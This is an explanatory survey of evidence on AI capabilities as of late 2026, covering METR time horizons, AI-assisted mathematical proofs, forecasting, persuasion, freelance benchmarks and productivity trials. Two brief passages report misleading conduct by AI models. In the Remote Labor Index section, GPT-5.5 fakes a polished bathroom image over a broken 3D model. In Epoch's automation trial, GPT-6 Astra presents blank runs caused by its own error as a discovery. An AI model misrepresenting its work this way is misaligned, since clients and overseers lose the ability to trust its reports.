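METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Even the measured times come from a few people, many of whom failed. In the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so a task that three people failed and a fourth finished in two hours can enter the data as a two-hour task.

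*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the data to test how much these uncertainties affect the results. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that many people fail are harder than their recorded times imply. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

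If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error would have to grow or shrink with task length to change the rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. The public data are not enough to check this.

A factor of 2.3 also changes the extrapolation only modestly, because it equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months of growth at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

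Familiarity with the project makes a larger difference to what a horizon means in practice. METR's contractors arrive knowing nothing about the project, much like a new employee or a freelancer. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take someone who knows the code between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. An employer choosing between an agent and an experienced colleague should therefore discount the published horizon heavily.

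### Tidy tasks in a narrow field

Most jobs contain work that METR's main suite leaves out, such as adapting when someone changes the requirements partway through or dealing with an unhappy client. The suite's tasks have clear instructions, a definite end and a score that software can calculate.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether resources were limited and whether the surroundings changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* emphasizes this result and notes that no model then tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. METR replies that performance on that half was rising about as fast as on the less messy half, with no sign of a plateau, which would mean that messiness delays AI progress but doesn't stop it.

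Both readings fit the 2025 data, but software could score even the messier half of the tasks. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, because code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. The same weakness appears outside METR. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work.

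The tasks also come from a narrow field. METR's 2025 comparison of domains estimated time horizons from other existing tests and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. Transformer's critic sees many of the same faults in those tests: annotators often guessed the human times, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If the tests share errors, their agreement only weakly confirms the trend.

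METR's selection rule may also make the domains look more alike than they are. METR left a test out of the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28. This is sensible, since a time horizon has no clear meaning where length hardly predicts success. But it means the comparison provides little information about fields where a task's difficulty for AI has little to do with how long it takes a person, which may include dealing with angry customers.

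### Half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, objects to the success rate used in the famous curve of AI task length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he emphasises that the curve shows 50% success, not 99% or even 90%. Most employers would consider 50% too low for work such as bookkeeping.

At any given time, the tasks AI can complete reliably are much shorter than those it can complete half the time. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but 25 minutes at 80%. On the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes.

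That last figure is unreliable, which is why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a rate similar to the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends have been very similar to each other.

But those two trends are linked. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit both ends separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, its curve can flatten, which lowers its 80% horizon even if it has not become worse at anything. In March, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The models may therefore be more reliable on short tasks than the headline figures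 imply, and somewhat less capable on long ones.

Low reliability matters less where the work is easy to check. A programmer who can run tests in a minute gains a great deal from an agent that succeeds half the time at a three-day job.

An objection from the opposite side is that people fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. By this measure, models would match people at tasks of any length by about 2026 or 2027. Comparing models with people is a good idea, but the data are poorly suited to it. Some of these contractors may have given up on tasks they could have finished in a job they cared about, which would set a low standard for the models to beat.

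### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that test results can rank AI models but cannot show how much better one is than another. No measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. If so, a steady doubling of task length does not establish that AI itself is improving steadily, let alone exponentially. Going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 could be a much larger or much smaller advance than going from one hour to two.

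*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, based on which models solved it. It did not assume that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

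Models had to cross that flat stretch before they reached 50 minutes in March 2025, so part of the growth up to then was easy, but the growth since has not been. Outside the flat stretch, Fithian found a nearly straight line, with each doubling of task length adding about the same difficulty. This supports the recent trend more than Lewis's argument would suggest.

Kwa and colleagues measured tasks by the time they take humans because this relates a test score to work that people recognise. A manager can understand "a three-day programming job" without knowing how much more capable a model must be to do it, so the measure serves this purpose even if each step up in task length does not require the same gain in ability. Extrapolation does require an assumption about how much harder longer tasks are for models, and Fithian's line is based on a suite with only 31 tasks of eight hours or more,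 most of them with estimated lengths.

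## Where AI already matches experts, field by field

METR's tasks come mostly from software, so they cannot show how AI compares with people in other fields. Each field has its own tests and human comparison group. In mathematics, the comparison group is researchers who tried and failed to solve a problem; in persuasion, it is debate champions; and in forecasting, it is people with years of proven accuracy.

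### Mathematics: problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of research-level maths problems with definite answers that software can check. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that the 300 problems in the first three tiers can take expert mathematicians hours or days. A harder fourth tier had another 50. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026.

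Most of that rise probably came from new abilities. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled many runs of the models then available and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems at least once. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it guessed that those models would stay below 70% however many times they tried. If so, a score of 94% includes many problems that the models of a year earlier could not have solved with any number of attempts.

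Some of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The corrections raised scores for all models but left their ranking much the same. Scores from before and after June are therefore not strictly comparable, and faulty problems may explain part of the apparent ceiling in 2025. OpenAI paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

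The FrontierMath benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a successor made up of 68 significant problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, according to its *AI in math*. All 68 were unsolved in August, so a model that solves one will have done something no mathematician had done by then.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By then, AI models had begun to solve famous open problems. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a tight limit on how wrong that estimate can be. For example, there are about 37.6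 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate misses by at most about 1.1 million, or three in every 100,000.

The zeta function turns one complex number into another. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from one easily described family, lie on a single line. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of these points lie on the line, up from the previous bound of at least 41.6%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude.

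The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write each step of an argument so exactly that a program can check it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. First, the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, since experts had already vetted it for Lean's shared library. Second, the code compiles. Third, it proves that exact statement. Finally, several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

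Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof also settles a more general version of the hypothesis.

### How much of the work people did

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in an easier area of mathematics, then directed the work towards one where two ideas might be combined. The work took months, and Claude supplied a key idea near the end. The proof is therefore evidence that an expert working with AI can do what experts alone could not, which is a weaker finding than that AI can do it alone.

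Other results needed less guidance. In October OpenAI released hundreds of proofs at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the number at 372 results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), while Williams (2026) gives 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can find even a good approximate answer (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P and NP differ).

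Even where nobody guided the model, people had usually posed the question and built many of the tools. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, for instance, posed a conjecture about polynomials and proved that, if it were true, a quantum computer would have no dramatic advantage over an ordinary one in answering yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. Most specialists already expected this, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture using its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026).

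The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, without creases. In December an OpenAI model disproved it by constructing spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. One of its two proofs uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, describes developing with two colleagues years earlier. The computer-checked version, written in Lean, follows the other proof. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean version covers only one such sphere, whereas the accompanying papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

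People were needed most in judging OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof and found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but people still had to check that this one proved what OpenAI had announced.

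AI models can do more than assist experts. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ steps, and for decades many computer scientists were sure that the best method would take roughly *n*². An OpenAI model proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found this doubly shocking because proving any value above 2 had looked nearly as hard as the most famous problem in the field.

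More than one company has this ability. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a problem researchers had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The problem is to show that a formula called the permanent cannot be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger lower bound than OpenAI's.

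### Proofs that people cannot yet read

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and the models are much worse at explaining that. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, could not read OpenAI's paper without help from AI. In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz complained that the paper included irrelevant citations and used earlier results without explaining why they applied.

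Alpöge published no paper on the Riemann proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used three AI models to help write a 265-page guide, but it relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper shows that the Lean proof accompanying the result does not match the written proof, so a successful check of the Lean code did not establish that the written argument was sound.

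Models are more useful for finding errors. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people using AI models had found problems in it.

Mathematicians have adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

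### Software: passing tests and writing code people want

METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks with a clear score. Models do less well at writing code that colleagues can understand and maintain, which professional programmers also have to do.

For two years the standard test of AI programming was SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks the result with automatic tests. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that it was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. Because of these errors, a difference of a few points between two leading models meant very little.

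Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 with a stricter standard, which is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. In the comparison that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, that model came first with 49.1%, meaning it met the maintainers' standard about half the time. Maintainers also reject plenty of human contributions, so the score doesn't mean the model is half as good as a programmer. Still, scores on tidier tests make models look much more capable than this.

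Frontier models also have different strengths. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests but scored 164 on Epoch's software index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Most earlier Claude models also lean towards software. The differences are small. Epoch AI's general index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, and at that pace a three-point lead amounts to less than three months of progress.

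### Forecasting: probably level with the best

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in past forecasting tournaments. This is a demanding standard because a group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts.

The test has two kinds of question. Software generates the dataset questions from templates. They cover how a published series, such as a share price or a count of armed clashes, will move. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. AI systems drew level on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

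Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters out what is stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another weighs their reasoning to produce the final probability. Human forecasting teams work in a similar way, so it is reasonable to compare the whole system with a group of people.

Across all questions combined, the evidence supports a tie between AI and the superforecasters better than an AI win. The institute's test for Cassi gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not demonstrate it, and the superforecasters could still have a modest lead, especially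 over the xAI and Google DeepMind systems.

The human results are also old, because superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the 2026 questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with people for autumn 2026. Until such a round is complete, the data support only the conclusion that AI and superforecasters are probably level. Superforecasters can also be wrong. Williams notes that those the institute surveyed gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

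### Persuasion: ahead of professionals

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with unusually skilled human persuaders. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

The donations were real, so the second result is harder to dismiss than a shift on a questionnaire, where people can report a change of mind without giving anything up. These results don't show that AI would beat a good salesperson at winning a contract. That may take months of meetings, and the buyer can check the promises against what arrives.

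### Office and physical work

People still clearly outperform AI at work that has no quick or agreed measure of success, such as METR's open-ended research tasks and the everyday jobs in Epoch AI's office.

AI is further behind in robotics. Hobbs and colleagues found models far weaker in simulated robotics than in software, and simulation probably overstates their ability, since real robots have to cope with slippery objects, worn parts and people who get in the way. But their evidence stops in October 2025, which makes it old given how quickly AI has advanced in other fields.

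A high score on a medical exam would leave doubt about how well an AI model would do on a hospital ward. Epic's sepsis tool raises the same doubt, even though it was a narrow predictor and not a frontier model, because it did well in validation but poorly in hospitals.

### Whether easy checking explains the pattern

| Field | Human comparison group | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Research mathematicians | Ahead on many famous problems, sometimes with expert guidance |
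| Short-term persuasion | Debate champions and professional canvassers | Ahead |
| Coding and optimisation with a clear score | Skilled people whom METR tested | Level or ahead |
| Forecasting | Median of a group of superforecasters | Probably level |
| Code that a project would accept | The standard of the project's maintainers | Behind: meets it about half the time |
| Research design and judgement | People whom METR compared with models | Behind |
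| Everyday office tasks | Epoch AI's standard for an employee | Behind |
| Robotics | People doing physical tasks | Behind in late 2025 |
| Explaining new mathematics | Mathematicians who write papers | Not well measured; early readers' complaints suggest behind |

The table leaves out medicine, law and laboratory science, which is no judgement on how well AI does them.

The usual explanation for this pattern is that AI improves fastest at verifiable tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and objective score. Mathematics and coding fit this explanation well, but contrasts within each field are stronger evidence, because the subject and the models stay the same and mainly the ease of checking differs. Software can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a paper is clear, and models are superb at writing valid proofs and poor at writing clear papers. Similarly, software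 can run a program's tests but cannot easily tell whether a maintainer will want to maintain the code.

In May 2026, Greg Burnham argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that designers of reasoning tests must now give up at least one of four things: using only text, keeping tasks short, making them easy to grade, and having human experts outperform AI. In other words, experts no longer reliably beat AI on short written tasks with clear answers. They may still lead where tasks are long or involve more than text, even if software can grade the results.

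Models still do badly at robotics, even though software in a simulation can tell at once whether a cup is on the shelf. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers can train models on an enormous written record of mathematics and programming, but they have nothing comparable for the movements of a hand. Software also scores the WeirdML benchmark automatically, yet reasoning models brought no clear change in the pace of progress on it. Quick scoring seems to help most where models have already learned a good deal and where developers have chosen to train them.

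Persuasion is the opposite kind of exception, because models overtook the professionals even though no program can check whether an argument will change someone's mind, and measuring that properly requires human subjects. One possible reason is that the older form of reinforcement learning, based on human ratings, gives models a lot of practice at pleasing readers. Another is that models can produce relevant facts faster than any canvasser. These explanations have not been tested against each other here, but both show how AI could surpass experts at work that software cannot grade.

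Forecasting falls in between, because outcomes are objective but may take months to arrive. Developers can avoid the delay by having models practise on questions already settled, provided the answers are not in the models' training data. Much of Cassi's success also seems to come from searching for news and combining several forecasts, which improve accuracy without further training.

Ease of checking therefore explains much of the unevenness, but it is a poor guide to which jobs are safe. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding has no answer key, takes months to plan and depends on several people whose wishes change. Persuasion has no answer key either, but that has not protected it from AI, so the length of the work and its dependence on other people may be more lasting obstacles.

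## Tests on paid work and trials with working professionals

Benchmark scores in mathematics or coding are hard to translate into a share of someone's job. Researchers can study paid work more directly in two ways. They can give an AI agent a whole project that a client once paid for and judge the result, which tests whether AI can replace the person. They can also randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which tests how much AI helps.

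### 240 freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* to test AI on whole projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They gathered 550 pieces of past work, mostly by paying freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork about $41 per sample. They kept 240 projects in 23 fields, including animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The freelancers valued this work at about $144,000 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

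Each project consists of a brief, input files and a freelancer's finished work. An agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of the judges think its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the agent passes.

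The judges agreed 94% of the time, and the research team rechecked every submission the judges passed. Agreement was probably easy in 2025, when most submissions had obvious faults and judges took an average of 11 minutes to reach a verdict. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to disagree more as the work improves.

### An advert that passed and a ring that failed

One brief called for two playful Halloween adverts for Facebook. They had to include the client's recipe photos, the words "Spooktacular Sale", a 20% discount and a coupon code. Manus, a commercial AI agent, made them with an image generator, and the judges accepted them.

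Another client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends. The freelancer had to supply a new 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Scale AI reports that in 2025 one agent ignored the client's image and sent two pictures of entirely new rings that did not match each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much better in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and the work fell short of a professional standard.

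The adverts needed a new picture that looked right, while the ring needed a precise change to an existing object, with the model and the pictures in agreement. Scale AI found that, across the 2025 results, agents did best when they could create something from scratch and worst when they had to edit or follow a long specification. Of the failed submissions, 46% were of poor quality, 36% had missing or incomplete parts, and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files, which a human freelancer would normally notice before sending.

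### From 2.5% to about 16%

Manus had the best automation rate in October 2025, at 2.5%. The projects it passed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5.

That last figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before testing was complete, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%, as does the July ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

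Better models account for only part of the sixfold rise. In 2025 some agents had an hour per project, and all had a budget of at most $30. In 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until the first agent fixed it. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the original tests probably understated what models could do. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and installed more software, which suggests that much of the later gain came from the models.

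If Fable 5 spent the full $150 of its larger budget on every attempt, with 15.8% of attempts accepted, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the average freelancer charged. Most attempts cost less than $150, and a client could save money by using AI only for the kinds of project it handles well, though someone would still have to check the results.

That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched the human judges' rate. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D model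 in the right software to catch this, and AI agents still use such software poorly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it cannot replace human judges.

### GDPval and a score of 85%

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on professional work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, with at least 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. Professionals devised the tasks from their own work, and experts compare the AI's answer with a professional's.

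The best score was 74% in February 2026, counting ties as well as wins. By April GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, has since run its own version on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. Brand and Burnham note that this version ranks models only against each other, so it cannot show how often models match professionals.

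| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts devised them for the test |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Usual output | Video, audio, designs and 3D models | Documents, spreadsheets and slides |
| Context | The brief contains everything needed | The task contains everything needed, apart from web research |
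| What counts as success | A client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie |
| GPT-5.5's score | 6.3% | 84.9% |

The evidence suggests that the greater length of the projects does not explain the gap. Within the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as the time a person would need rises, so time horizons describe performance well on coding tasks but not on these projects. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

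Missing context doesn't explain the gap either, because both tests supply nearly all the information a worker needs. A third test, Mercor's APEX-Agents, deliberately adds duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects to its banking, consulting and legal tasks. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on a revised version of the test, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Models can evidently handle some clutter when the answer is text, as it is in about 90% of these tasks.

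File types matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, where language models are strongest. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing because AI could already do much of it, and most of the remaining work requires graphical software. The agents also had to use free programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD because Photoshop and Fusion 360 do not run on the test machines, so some of the failures may reflect poor tools.

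The pass rule probably widens the gap. An expert comparing two reports can prefer the AI's even if both contain mistakes, but a client can't use a corrupt video file, however good the script was. Requiring complete work also lowers scores in OSWorld 2.0, a test of multi-hour computer tasks that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses in the newsletter *Import AI 464*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

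Epoch AI found a similar difference in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in October, yet a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. For one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Epoch has started using AI to make basic charts, a simpler job, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try.

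### Developers who were slower and felt faster

Most people who use AI at work do part of the job themselves, so an agent's failure to finish a project is weak evidence of how useful it is to them. Their own estimates of its usefulness are also unreliable, as METR showed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). For this trial, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 repairs and improvements they intended to make, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on the easy tasks, which would have made it look faster than it was.

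The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

Because the trial had only 16 developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 40%. The developers were also unusual in that they knew their code extremely well and had high standards for it, so AI had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. The result was good evidence that programmers could badly misjudge their own speed, but it did not show that AI slowed programmers in general.

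It is also out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up, published in February, in which newer AI appeared to speed developers up noticeably. But METR no longer considers the method reliable, because some developers declined to take part as they did not want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. That would save 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, METR will measure no saving. METR thinks its raw results understated the benefit for this reason.

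Timing each task can also miss the gains from working with several agents at once. A developer who supervises three agents might finish three one-hour tasks in the same hour, which triples output without shortening any task. METR is looking at other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave behind.

### Product developers and office workers

Trials in other occupations have found clearer benefits, though for different kinds of work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product-development problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Expert evaluators scored the proposals, so the results don't show whether customers would buy the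 products.

For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. They gave randomly chosen employees an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the experiment, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers did not detect any change in the amount or mix of tasks people did. They measured time, so they could not tell whether the emails had become better or worse.

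### Clients, responsibility and the rest of the firm

The Remote Labor Index does not test finding clients or working out what they want, which make up a large part of freelance work. The freelancers it recruited had won and completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. The agents received a finished brief and were told not to ask questions. The index also excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on talking to people. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent could pass every project and still do worse than people at the work the index leaves out.

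Nobody relies on the work produced in these tests either, so a judge who misses an error loses nothing. When an architect gives a client a faulty floor plan, the client may demand a correction or sue. An employer replacing the architect would need to decide who checks the drawings and who pays for mistakes, and an automation rate does not include those costs.

Because of these omissions, people disagree about what a high score would mean. Brand and Burnham expect that professionals would become managers of AI and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Clark asks what would happen to online employment if the automation rate reached 80%, and expects companies with very few staff to take over parts of the economy. The list of projects stays fixed, though, even as the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are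 already combining tasks in new ways.

Randomised trials keep the human worker, who can still talk to the client and take responsibility for mistakes. But they usually change one person's tools while colleagues, managers and procedures stay the same, so bottlenecks elsewhere in the firm can cancel out the time saved. To measure what happens when a firm reorganises around AI, researchers would have to assign whole firms at random and follow them for years, and the models in the trial would be obsolete by then.

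## What AI companies' internal records show

Nobody has run that experiment on whole firms, but the companies that build frontier models have reorganised their own work around AI more than most. Much of that work is software, and their staff can use new models before customers can. If AI didn't speed up work there, there would be little reason to expect it to do so soon in a hospital or a tax office. But the companies choose what to publish, and Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has reason to look advanced to investors and careful to regulators.

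### How often OpenAI's agents finish a task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures coding agents' success on tasks that its researchers have actually given them. An AI classifier reads the record of each task, estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

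On 18 November OpenAI updated the figures in a second *Research acceleration* report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

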